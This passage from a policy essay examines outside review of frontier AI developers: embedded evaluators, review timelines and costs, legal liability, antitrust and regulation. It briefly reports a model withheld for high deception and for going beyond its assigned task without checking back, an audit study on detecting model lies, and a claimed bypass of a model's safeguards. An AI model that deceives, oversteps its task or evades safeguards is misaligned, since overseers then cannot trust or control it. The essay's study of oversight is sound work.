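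The Federal Reserve publishes its members' words under their names, and Epic's lawyers were trying to win a case against Google. An embedded evaluator bound by confidentiality does neither, so its presence should affect staff less, provided that a court can't easily obtain the evaluator's notes. Nobody seems to have measured this effect at an AI company. Anthropic and METR could start by asking the staff whose channels METR can read whether they now write differently.

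Some employees have asked for more contact with outsiders. In June 2024 thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. The signatories are unlikely to be typical of their colleagues, but reviewers most need to hear from people like them. They would be more candid in a private interview, where they could say things they wouldn't write where their manager could read them.

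Protecting employees' candor is a good reason not to publish their words with their names attached, and a fairly good reason not to let a reviewer browse every internal channel at will. It doesn't justify limits on private interviews, because giving an employee with doubts about a release one more person to talk to doesn't make them less free to speak.

### The same reviewer at two companies

METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, with the same security practices and the same interest in keeping secrets at each. Anthropic gave it a general role and nearly the same access as its own risk assessors, while OpenAI limited METR's first assessment there to one training run. METR's trustworthiness can't explain the difference, unless OpenAI knows something about its dealings with METR that it hasn't made public.

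OpenAI's situation differs from Anthropic's in other ways. OpenAI took on four groups at once, and giving all of them free access to its internal messages would be riskier than giving it to one. It also believed that employees had just mishandled sensitive information, which would naturally make it cautious. Anthropic's arrangement is only two months old, so problems with it may not have appeared yet. Anthropic has also cut much of the evidence from what METR publishes, despite giving METR broad access, so readers don't necessarily learn more from Anthropic's reviews than they will from OpenAI's.

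Even so, Anthropic's example makes it hard to argue that a frontier developer can't function with outside evaluators working among its staff. OpenAI would have to argue that the drawbacks of such access outweigh the benefits, or that its own circumstances make the drawbacks unusually large, and it hasn't publicly argued either. Starting with one training run is defensible for a pilot, as is keeping reviewers out of personnel and legal channels. The rule about employees who aren't on the approved list is much harder to defend. OpenAI could let them speak to assessors in confidence, under the same ban on publishing secrets, without opening its Slack to outsiders.

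## Would outside review make decisions too slow?

Outside review takes up a company's time even when the company trusts the reviewer completely. The company earns nothing from a new model while it waits for the reviewer's verdict, and rivals are selling their models in the meantime. The engineers needed to help the reviewer are often the people the company needs for its next model. An outside body that could veto decisions might also act too slowly in an emergency.

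AI companies have said little of this publicly about outside review. OpenAI has come closest to making the argument about rivals. In *Updating our preparedness framework* (April 2025), it wrote that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In a later post, summarized in ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argued that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind. Both statements are about safety measures in general. On the argument about engineers, AI Lab Watch quotes Anthropic's early remark that working with METR took "significant science and engineering support on our end". No major developer seems to have made the emergency argument about outside reviewers, perhaps because no reviewer has had a veto. Companies complain more often that state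 laws slow innovation.

### How long reviewers have had

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. TechBriefly's *openai speeds ai testing sparks safety concerns* (2025) reports that the testing timeline for o3, which OpenAI was about to release, was under a week. METR had about three weeks to test o3 but still described its evaluation as relatively short.

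OpenAI denied lowering its standards for speed, according to dig.watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems at the time, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. OpenAI also said it had built automated tests that could keep up with a "faster cadence" of new models, while experts continued to do slower "deep dives".

This answer is reasonable for dangers that OpenAI already knows how to test for, because a computer can run those tests overnight. It is less convincing for dangers nobody has thought of yet, like the ones GPT-4's testers took two months to find. Companies rarely publish how long outsiders had with a model, so it's hard to tell whether these periods have grown since 2025.

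METR's 2026 assessments varied greatly in length. Its August investigation at OpenAI took three researchers six days. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that the investigation covered only seven questions agreed in advance and the investigators couldn't query the main model involved. METR's spring pilot took four weeks, and its study of Anthropic's research speed took eleven. Reviewers can evidently answer a narrow question in a week but need months for a broad one.

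Long reviews go out of date. METR published its review of Anthropic's automated-research risks on November 5, but it assessed the models Anthropic had on July 15, sixteen weeks earlier. If METR is right that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before, they change roughly as much in sixteen weeks as they used to in thirty-two. The problem will probably get worse, since METR found no clear obstacle to further acceleration.

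Companies can fairly object that by the time a thorough review is finished, they may have already replaced the models it describes. That makes the review less useful, but it doesn't slow the company down. There is no evidence that Anthropic held back a model while METR finished its work.

### What a review costs the company

When AI Lab Watch wrote about Anthropic's work with METR in 2024, Anthropic had not explained why it took so much engineering. AI Lab Watch accepted that deep access might be hard to provide, but couldn't see why an ordinary interface to the model, including a version without safety filters, would be hard to share. Anthropic may simply have had to build the tools for the first time. METR was one of the first outside groups to test whether a model could carry out long tasks on its own, and in 2023 few companies had tools for that.

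Embedded evaluators need less special engineering because they can use tools the company has already built for its staff, but they do need staff to talk to. If each of METR's fifteen or so interviews at Anthropic took an hour, plus an hour of preparation, they used about thirty hours of staff time, less than one engineer's working week. The true total was certainly higher, because Anthropic's staff also had to gather data, check drafts and decide on redactions. Even if it was twenty times as high, it would be 600 hours, or about fifteen weeks of one person's work.

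The cost of outside review also looks modest. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its six-week pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. By comparison, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. Outside reviewers would have to run an enormous number of tests to use a similar amount.

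Companies have a better argument that outside review takes up the time of particular employees. When OpenAI's monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Reviewers want to interview people on those same teams, who may also be preparing a launch. A company can reasonably ask reviewers to send their questions in batches and to avoid launch week. If it hosts several review groups, as OpenAI does, it can prepare the same logs for all of them at once. But a shortage of engineers is a poor reason to withhold existing meeting minutes and test reports, since someone only has to find them and remove any private material.

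### Deeper access can mean less testing

A company can also slow a review by restricting access. Goyal and colleagues studied how far more data or computing power can make up for an auditor's lack of access. They used a small neural network as a simulated auditor and varied how much of the audited model's internals it could access, how many of the model's answers it could use, and how large it was. They use "compute" to mean only the auditor's size, and they didn't measure staff or calendar time.

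Goyal and colleagues tested how well an auditor could distinguish lies from honest answers in transcripts from four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They scored it on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Without access to the models' internals, the auditor scored 0.90 using 3,000 transcripts. With access to the last internal layer before the output, it scored 0.92 using only 100 transcripts and 0.98 using all 3,000. Access to each deeper layer added 0.01 or less on average, and using an auditor 25 times as large added at most 0.035.

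In a second experiment, the auditor tried to catch a developer that secretly replaced a model's answer with its answer to a different question. If the auditor saw only the model's final prediction, its score stayed at about 0.5 regardless of how much data or computing power it had. Access to the model's internals helped considerably. But when the auditor measured whether a model treated two groups differently, asking more questions reduced the error by up to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The main result is that no single kind of access suits every audit, and that an auditor can sometimes, but not always, substitute one resource for another.

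For lie detection, then, access to one internal layer helped more than having thirty times as many transcripts. This could save a lot of time if each transcript came from a test that takes an AI agent several hours, but much less if the tests were short questions, since a model can answer thousands of those quickly. The company's engineers would also have to make the layer available, but only once for each type of model.

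The experiments also show that a quick automated check can miss kinds of lies it wasn't trained on. With full access and the most data, the simulated auditor scored 0.99 on the kind of lie it had trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds, and more data often made it slightly worse on the new ones. Human reviewers need time to look for behavior that their tests weren't designed to catch.

### A release every eight weeks

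Suppose Northgate, the hypothetical developer, finishes a model every eight weeks and a full outside review takes six weeks. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | First three releases | Full findings on the first model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside review | Weeks 8, 16, 24 | Never | Outsiders rely on Northgate's word |
| Full review before each release | Weeks 14, 22, 30 | Week 14 | Every model is six weeks late |
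| Review of the whole company twice a year, in weeks 1–6 and 27–32 | Weeks 8, 16, 24 | Week 32 | The public uses the model for 24 weeks first |
| One-week check before release, full review afterward | Weeks 9, 17, 25 | Week 15 | The public uses the model for six weeks first |

With a full review before each release, Northgate still releases a model every eight weeks, but each one is six weeks late. If a rival finishes equally good models on the same days and releases them at once, Northgate will be a model behind for six weeks out of every eight. That is a serious handicap in a market where customers can switch easily.

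Some of this delay is avoidable. Northgate would run its own tests anyway. If those take two weeks and the reviewers work alongside its staff, the review adds only four weeks. Reviewers could also start with a nearly finished version, although they would have to repeat some tests on the final one.

A slower review would delay decisions much more. If each review took eleven weeks, as METR's study at Anthropic did, a single team couldn't keep up. The first model would wait eleven weeks, the second fourteen and the third seventeen. If Northgate could find a second team, the wait would stay at eleven weeks.

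Reviewing the whole company twice a year wouldn't delay any release. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a similar plan to assess each company periodically as a whole instead of assessing a single model. Reviews like these suit things that change slowly, such as whether staff follow the release procedure. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs $300,000–$600,000, so two reviews a year would cost roughly $0.6–1.2 million, compared with $2–4 million to review every release. But Northgate's first model would have been in public use for almost half a year before outsiders reported on it.

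A short check followed by a full review looks like the best compromise for most releases. Northgate loses a week, but it gets the full findings two weeks before its next release, in time to fix a problem that both models share. It can also restrict or withdraw the model that is already out. Neither would work if Northgate had published the model's weights, because it couldn't recall downloaded copies. In that case, the full review should happen before release.

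A check tied to public release can still come too late if the model causes harm while Northgate's staff are using it internally. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors examine a company's governance and safety culture periodically, conduct extra reviews after major changes or serious incidents, and use automated monitoring for things that change quickly. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when those assumptions no longer held. The researchers warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

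Under a plan like this, a minor update might get a one-week check, while a model that could cross a danger threshold would wait for the full review. Northgate would have an incentive to call everything a minor update, so the reviewer should have a say in which updates count as minor. The need for speed is a good reason to refuse a six-week review of every routine release, but not to refuse a one-week check or a review that doesn't delay the release.

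### Emergencies

OpenAI's monitoring rules show how quickly a company may have to act. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An outside board that meets once a month could not make such decisions, and even a reviewer on call might struggle to make them in time.

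Outside review doesn't have to slow a company's response to most emergencies, because most call for the company to stop something, and a veto can leave out decisions to stop. A company could agree to seek approval before it releases a dangerous model, begins an unusually large training run or removes a safeguard, and remain free to pause a run or switch off a model whenever it likes.

An emergency that calls for releasing a model is harder to handle. Suppose criminals are exploiting a flaw in hospital software, and Northgate has an unreleased model that could find and repair it. Waiting six weeks for a review could do far more harm than releasing the model. Northgate might immediately give the model to a few hospital security teams, tell the reviewer the same day, and need approval to continue beyond two weeks. It might be tempted to declare emergencies too often, but this would be harder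 to get away with if the reviewer could publish a list of them.

The emergency argument therefore supports adding exceptions to a reviewer's veto. It doesn't apply to reviewers who can test models, read documents and publish findings but can't block a decision. No major developer is known to have given outside reviewers more power than that.

### Delays that companies choose

AI companies already delay models for their own reasons, and sometimes cancel them. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because of the model's cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. It said its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier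 research". When Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos in June, its product chief told Axios the company was being "deliberately more conservative".

OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra. On September 28, it confirmed that it wouldn't release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It gave up a valuable product because of its own test results, so it evidently doesn't think speed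 outweighs everything else.

These delays also left time for outside review. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra on August 7 and launched it in September, at least three weeks later. Outside reviewers could have done a short assessment in those weeks without delaying the launch further.

A company could reply that choosing a delay is very different from having one imposed while rivals carry on. It can choose a convenient moment and end the delay when it is satisfied. OpenAI had plenty of new products to sell when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. A reviewer might not have chosen such a convenient time. Safety could also suffer if only the more careful companies accept long reviews, because they could fall behind the careless ones, and the most capable models would then come from companies that nobody had reviewed.

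Delay is a strong objection to imposing a long review on one company alone. It is much weaker if every leading developer faces the same review, because none of them gains an advantage over the others. Developers outside the arrangement, perhaps in other countries, could still gain on them, so a very long review would still hurt the companies subject to it. A one-week check probably wouldn't affect any company's competitive position much.

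OpenAI seems to accept part of this reasoning. It has proposed that all leading developers show they have adequate safeguards before building models beyond agreed limits. ai-today.org reports that OpenAI hasn't said exactly where the first limit should be or how a developer would show that its safeguards are adequate. But if the problem is that a developer's rivals won't hold back when it does, common rules are a sensible solution, and those rules could include outside review.

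Competition is also a reason to involve outsiders. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements in response to a rival's release, although OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed and to announce the adjustment publicly. The people making that judgment would work for a company that was losing customers while they deliberated. An outside reviewer could help without delaying the decision, by checking the evidence and telling the public whether the risks had changed.

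## Would outside findings expose companies to lawsuits?

A reviewer's report is a dated, written record of a company's weaknesses by an author whom the company can't easily call biased, so it would be useful to a lawyer suing the company. A customer harmed by the company's AI agent could use the report to show that the company knew about the fault, and an investor could compare it with what the company was telling the market that month.

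### How often companies give this reason

AI companies rarely argue in public that outside findings would expose them to lawsuits. They often complain about liability, but mostly for harm their models cause, not about reviewers creating evidence. In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest models that would also have required yearly outside audits. Meta and several trade associations objected that it would make developers liable for what other people did with their models. In a letter that July, Anthropic asked lawmakers to rely less on enforcement before any harm and more on holding companies responsible after a catastrophe, with courts weighing the quality of a company's safety plan. This request suggests that Anthropic was not afraid to let courts read its safety documents.

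A company can be sued for leaving an important risk out of the filing it makes before selling shares to the public, so Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, is a good place to look for the lawsuit argument. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the filing's risk section at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes another warning, about "disproportionate regulatory action" against the company for its views on safety.

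The warnings in Anthropic's S-1 that drew attention were about disasters, politics and regulators, not evaluators' reports. The filing is long enough that a sentence about evaluators could easily have gone unnoticed, but Anthropic hasn't made legal risk a prominent reason for declining outside evaluation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will host embedded evaluators whether or not other companies do, while the rest of its plan for slowing down depends on others joining in. Any legal risk Anthropic saw in evaluators evidently didn't deter it from planning to host them.

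Others make this argument on the companies' behalf. The State of AI, a commentary site, wrote before the filing that a frank prospectus would help "every plaintiff's lawyer, short seller and hostile senator". Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith auditing, so they evidently think the risk of liability deters someone.

A company that declined oversight for fear of lawsuits would have good reason not to say so, because admitting that it didn't want findings in writing would look bad in court. Lawyers do act on a similar fear in cybersecurity. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty lawyers, investigators, insurers and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers handling data breaches often told investigators not to write a report, or to leave out recommendations, in case a plaintiff got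 hold of them. Lawyers for at least one AI company have probably given similar advice, but there is no public evidence that any developer turned a reviewer away because of it.

### How a review could end up in court

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. A confidentiality agreement between a developer and a reviewer doesn't prevent this, and the plaintiff can also subpoena the reviewer's notes. A judge can limit who sees the documents, which protects trade secrets from rivals, but the plaintiff's lawyers can still read them.

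The bank Capital One tried to keep such a report out of court after hackers took the data of about 100 million Americans in 2019. Its lawyers had hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate, and the bank argued that Mandiant wrote the report to prepare for litigation. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand it over, concluding that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, and it had shared the report with about fifty employees, four regulators and its accountants. A plaintiff could probably get an AI evaluator's report more easily, because nobody commissions one as legal advice.

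Such a report could prove that the company knew of a danger. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fuel tank that caught fire in a collision. The evidence included Ford's own crash tests, which had revealed the weakness, and estimates of how little a fix would have cost. Anthropic already warns in its prospectus that AI models could "take harmful actions independently and at scale", so it would struggle to claim it didn't know of the general danger. A reviewer's finding would hurt it more because it would be specific, for example that the company's monitoring missed a particular kind of agent in March.

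Companies also have to be careful with legal advice. The law normally keeps a company's confidential requests for legal advice, and its lawyers' answers, out of court, but the company usually loses that protection against everyone if it shows them to an outsider. Courts are more lenient about material lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. In *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), an appeals court held that Dow Chemical could show such material to its independent auditor without losing protection, because the auditor wasn't its opponent. A developer can fairly withhold its lawyers' advice from reviewers, but this covers few of the records reviewers want. The protection covers the advice, not the underlying facts, so emailing a test log to a lawyer doesn't make the log protected.

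Finally, private findings can contradict public claims. Investors can sue over a statement that misled them about something important, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can act against a company that misleads its customers. In 2018, Google staff found a fault in the Google+ social network that had exposed users' private data. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators. Google's parent, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors hadn't materially changed, and the fault didn't become public until months later. Investors sued, and an appeals court let the case proceed in 2021, partly because Alphabet had described something that had already happened as a possibility. The company settled for $350 million in 2024.

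AI companies make many public claims that a reviewer could contradict. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* states that the company regularly updates its usage policy and its methods of detecting misuse. If a reviewer found that the company hadn't updated its detection methods for a year, that statement would become a legal problem. The August risk report's wording about research speed might also become one if anyone could show that it had mattered to investors. But a company can avoid this kind of liability by correcting the claim. It could also make false claims less likely by asking a reviewer to check them before publication.

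### The FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC is already collecting the documents it would need for such a comparison. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that on October 14 the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas and ran to more than fifty pages each. The FTC asked for records of security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, so its staff will be able to compare what the companies knew with what they told customers. On the same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

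OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). On October 26 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that people at other AI companies have received similar demands, though the agency has named only Anthropic. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

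Refusing outside review wouldn't have kept either company out of this investigation, which followed incidents that the companies' own models caused. The FTC can demand the companies' own records of those incidents. Developers write incident logs, risk reports and thousands of internal messages that a court or regulator can obtain as easily as a reviewer's report. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers set up their own audit departments, with wide access to internal information and a direct line to the board. Those departments' reports would usually be open to discovery too. A company that keeps such records but refuses outside review for fear of lawsuits is being inconsistent.

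The investigation gives companies some grounds for caution. Curi reports that the FTC plans to send demands to "third party AI organizations", without saying which. If evaluators are among them, a company's confidentiality agreement won't keep their files from the government. Anthropic is also fighting the Pentagon in court and expects hostile treatment from the administration, so it may reasonably worry that officials will read a reviewer's candid criticism selectively, even if its findings are accurate. But that worry applies just as much to Anthropic's own candid documents.

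### What an audit does to the negligence formula

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand turned this into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. A defendant should take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the harm. Judges seldom fill in actual numbers, but the formula shows why a company might not want to know P.

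Suppose Northgate could spend $4 million a year on a monitoring system that would stop its agents from damaging customers' computers. Such damage would cost $500 million, and Northgate estimates from its own tests that the probability is 0.5% a year. The expected harm is $2.5 million a year, which is less than the system costs, so Northgate may lawfully do without it. Then an outside reviewer discovers that the tests missed a common kind of failure and estimates the probability at 3.2%. The agents are no more dangerous than before, but the estimated harm rises to $16 million a year, and doing without the system becomes negligent.

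Northgate would be poorly advised to turn down the reviewer for fear of lawsuits, because courts consider what a careful company would have found out as well as what the company knew. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the court held a tugboat company responsible for having no working radios to receive a storm warning, even though most of its competitors didn't carry them either. An AI developer therefore can't count on the defense that hardly anyone in its industry gets audited.

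The formula also applies to the review itself. Suppose Northgate should have expected a 10% chance that the true probability was 3.2% and a 90% chance that it was only 0.2%, for an average of 0.5%. A basic review costs about $0.5 million, and Northgate would have a 10% chance of having to buy the $4 million system, so the expected cost is $0.9 million. The review would prevent an average of $1.6 million in harm (10% of $16 million), so skipping it was negligent. If the chance of finding the higher probability were below about 4%, the review wouldn't be worth its cost, but after the incidents of 2026 a frontier developer would struggle to argue that the chance was so low.

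The law can treat deliberate ignorance more severely than carelessness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that people who believe a fact is probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it can count as knowing it. Plaintiffs also cite a lack of testing in lawsuits against AI companies. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had squeezed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

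Avoiding a review can still save a company money when lawsuits are hard to win. If injured customers could prove their case against an unreviewed Northgate only one time in ten, its expected damages would be $0.25 million, below the $0.9 million for the review and any monitoring it led to. But the company would save that money at the expense of people it had harmed who couldn't prove it, so it can't reasonably offer this as a justification.

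Companies have a better argument about uncertain findings. A reviewer might list ten possible weaknesses, and the company might fix seven and reasonably decide that the other three are false alarms. If one of those three later causes a disaster, a jury will read the warning knowing how things turned out, and the company's decision may look reckless. This risk is real even for a company that fixes every problem it believes in. The company can record its reasons at the time it rejects a finding, and ask the reviewer to state how confident they are in each one, but neither step would fully protect it from being judged in hindsight.

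### Competition law and shared evaluators

Under competition law, the companies' cooperation with each other could itself be illegal. Six days after Amodei's September pledge, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the subscribers treated the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development as an illegal agreement among competitors.

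The plaintiffs will have to show that there was an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that it isn't enough for competitors to behave alike. Several chief executives praising the same idea in public seems like weak evidence of a deal, unless private messages support it. If the companies did make a deal, good intentions might not be a defense. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but in 1978 the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous.

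A shared evaluator could create some of the same risk. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and competitors can break the law by coordinating through a common partner. If METR told OpenAI when Anthropic's next model was due, the two companies could time their releases around each other. But large accounting firms audit direct competitors every year without passing one client's plans to another, and METR's confidentiality rules already forbid such leaks.

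The legal risk would be greater if the companies agreed to hold back any model their shared evaluator objected to, because the evaluator's judgment would then limit what all of them sold. No developer has given an evaluator such a veto, and each could promise separately to follow an evaluator's advice without consulting the others. Competition law is therefore a serious concern for a joint pause but a weak reason for one company to refuse to host a reviewer.

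Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work doesn't need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department and the FTC set a precedent for such guidance in 2014, when they jointly stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break competition law. A similar statement on shared evaluators wouldn't need an act of Congress and would probably settle most of the uncertainty.

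### Protecting outside researchers

Independent researchers also fear lawsuits from AI companies. Companies' terms of use often forbid the kind of probing that safety research requires, so a researcher who gets a chatbot to produce dangerous instructions may lose the account or, in theory, be sued. In March 2024 more than 100 researchers, journalists and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbor, a promise to protect researchers who meet set conditions. The proposal came with a paper by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024).

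The signatories wanted companies to promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows normal rules for reporting vulnerabilities. They also wanted a fair way to appeal account suspensions. Neither request would stop a company from acting against someone who was really trying to build a weapon.

This protection matters less to embedded evaluators, whose contracts already permit their work, than to people who test public models without the company's invitation. A company can grant it on its own, and doing so would have little downside beyond some embarrassing findings. But it wouldn't protect the company from lawsuits by its customers. That protection would have to come from courts or lawmakers.

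### What happened with environmental audits

Lawmakers have tried to remove this fear before. In the early 1990s the brewer Coors studied its own emissions, found that it was releasing far more pollution than anyone had realized, and told the state of Colorado. The state fined Coors about $1 million, then cut the fine to less than a quarter of that. Other companies concluded that it was safer not to check their own emissions. Oregon had passed a law in 1993 to protect companies' environmental audits, Colorado followed in 1994, and more than 20 states eventually had similar protections.

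Some of these laws created an audit privilege, which keeps the audit report out of court. Others offered immunity, which reduces or removes penalties for a company that reports a violation and fixes it. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed privilege because it thought secrecy would help polluters hide evidence. From 1996 it instead offered lower fines to companies that found violations themselves and promptly disclosed and corrected them.

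A 1998 study by the National Conference of State Legislatures found little sign that these state privilege laws had made companies audit more. Nobody knows how many violations the laws helped to hide, because outsiders aren't allowed to see the privileged reports.

The evidence for leniency in return for disclosure is better but still mixed. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations when they had immunity from prosecution for those violations, and when regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. Their *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that companies that reported violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance. But Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) found that the violations companies disclosed under the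 EPA's policy were typically minor compared with those the agency found itself.

An AI company, too, could choose which violations to disclose, and would presumably start with the small ones. An outside reviewer could make this harder by deciding what to examine. Privilege would be a poor fit for outside review anyway, because a developer that wants public trust has to let the reviewer publish something, and publication would normally end the secrecy that privilege depends on.

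### A safe harbor for companies that fix what reviewers find

Brundage and colleagues propose targeted safe harbors that depend on auditors following established best practices. These should avoid a "liability gap", where nobody has to pay for a harm. They also suggest that companies give the full audit report to their directors and, in some cases, regulators, and publish a redacted version. That would protect sensitive details but wouldn't keep the full report from a plaintiff.

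A law could protect a company more directly by limiting how plaintiffs use the report. If Northgate gave a qualified reviewer proper access and fixed a serious fault within, say, 60 days, customers harmed during those 60 days couldn't use the report to prove negligence. They could still sue using other evidence, such as Northgate's own logs. If Northgate did nothing, the protection would lapse. If Northgate disputed a finding, it could keep the protection by getting a second reviewer to agree with the company in writing, which would reduce the hindsight problem. A related Ohio law from 2018 gives companies with a recognized cybersecurity program a defense against certain data breach lawsuits.

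Such a safe harbor wouldn't necessarily persuade Northgate to accept review. In the example above, Northgate was put off by the $0.9 million cost of the review and the monitoring system, which protection from damages wouldn't reduce. But if customers could win four in ten cases against an unreviewed developer instead of one in ten, Northgate's expected damages would rise to $1 million, and the review would become the cheaper choice. A legislature could raise customers' chances by requiring courts to presume that a developer that refused review was negligent unless it proved otherwise. Short and Toffel's finding about enforcement is consistent with this, since companies came forward more readily after a regulator had already pursued them.

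Insurers could have a similar effect without a new law by charging unreviewed developers more. Brundage and colleagues want governments to quickly decide whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to have explicit cover for those risks. Insurance can't be enough on its own if Anthropic is right that a catastrophe might cost more than all insurers together could pay. Lawsuits have a similar limit, because a company can't pay out more than it has.

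## Should regulators do the overseeing instead of private bodies?

Lawsuits and insurance payouts come after someone has been hurt, while a government can set rules beforehand, send in inspectors and punish a company that keeps them out. AI companies have often said that national governments should take the lead on frontier AI. They have used this argument mainly against state laws, and no major developer seems to have turned away a private reviewer by saying a regulator should do the work instead. But some of those state laws would have required private audits, so the argument could still keep private reviewers out.

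### The case for a regulator

A private reviewer usually gets access because the company invited it, and it needs the company's goodwill to be invited back. It is also unelected. That matters little for a factual question, such as whether a monitoring system was on in July, but people generally expect officials they can vote out to decide how much risk of mass death the public should bear for the sake of a useful product.

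A state also has powers that no private reviewer has. It can demand documents under threat of a fine, and it can impose one rule on every developer, which removes most of the objection that delay would put a developer behind its competitors. It can also protect secrets with criminal law. A US federal employee who leaks a company's trade secrets can go to prison, while a careless private evaluator mostly risks a lawsuit.

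A government can restrict access to a model, which a private body such as METR can't do, however alarming its report. Washington did this abruptly in June 2026. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models. The Commerce Department then required a license before any foreigner could use them. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* explains that the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, and that Anthropic complied by switching off both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all its customers.

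It is much less clear that the government used this power well. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that the American and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release. The Commerce Department acted after another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards. S&P Global reports that when a member of Congress pressed the head of the department's export-control bureau on whether his staff had done their own analysis, he pointed to CAISI and said the government makes "its own independent assessments". The department lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the episode as part of a shift toward ad hoc government control. A regulator can compel a company for bad reasons as easily as good ones, so it needs to publish its rules and let companies appeal.

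### What gives a private board power

A company can also give a private body some real authority. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) identifies five choices: what the board is responsible for, its legal form, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and what resources it gets. The paper gives options for each and doesn't insist on a single design. A board that only advises, has no staff and sees only what managers send it would be weak on most of these points.

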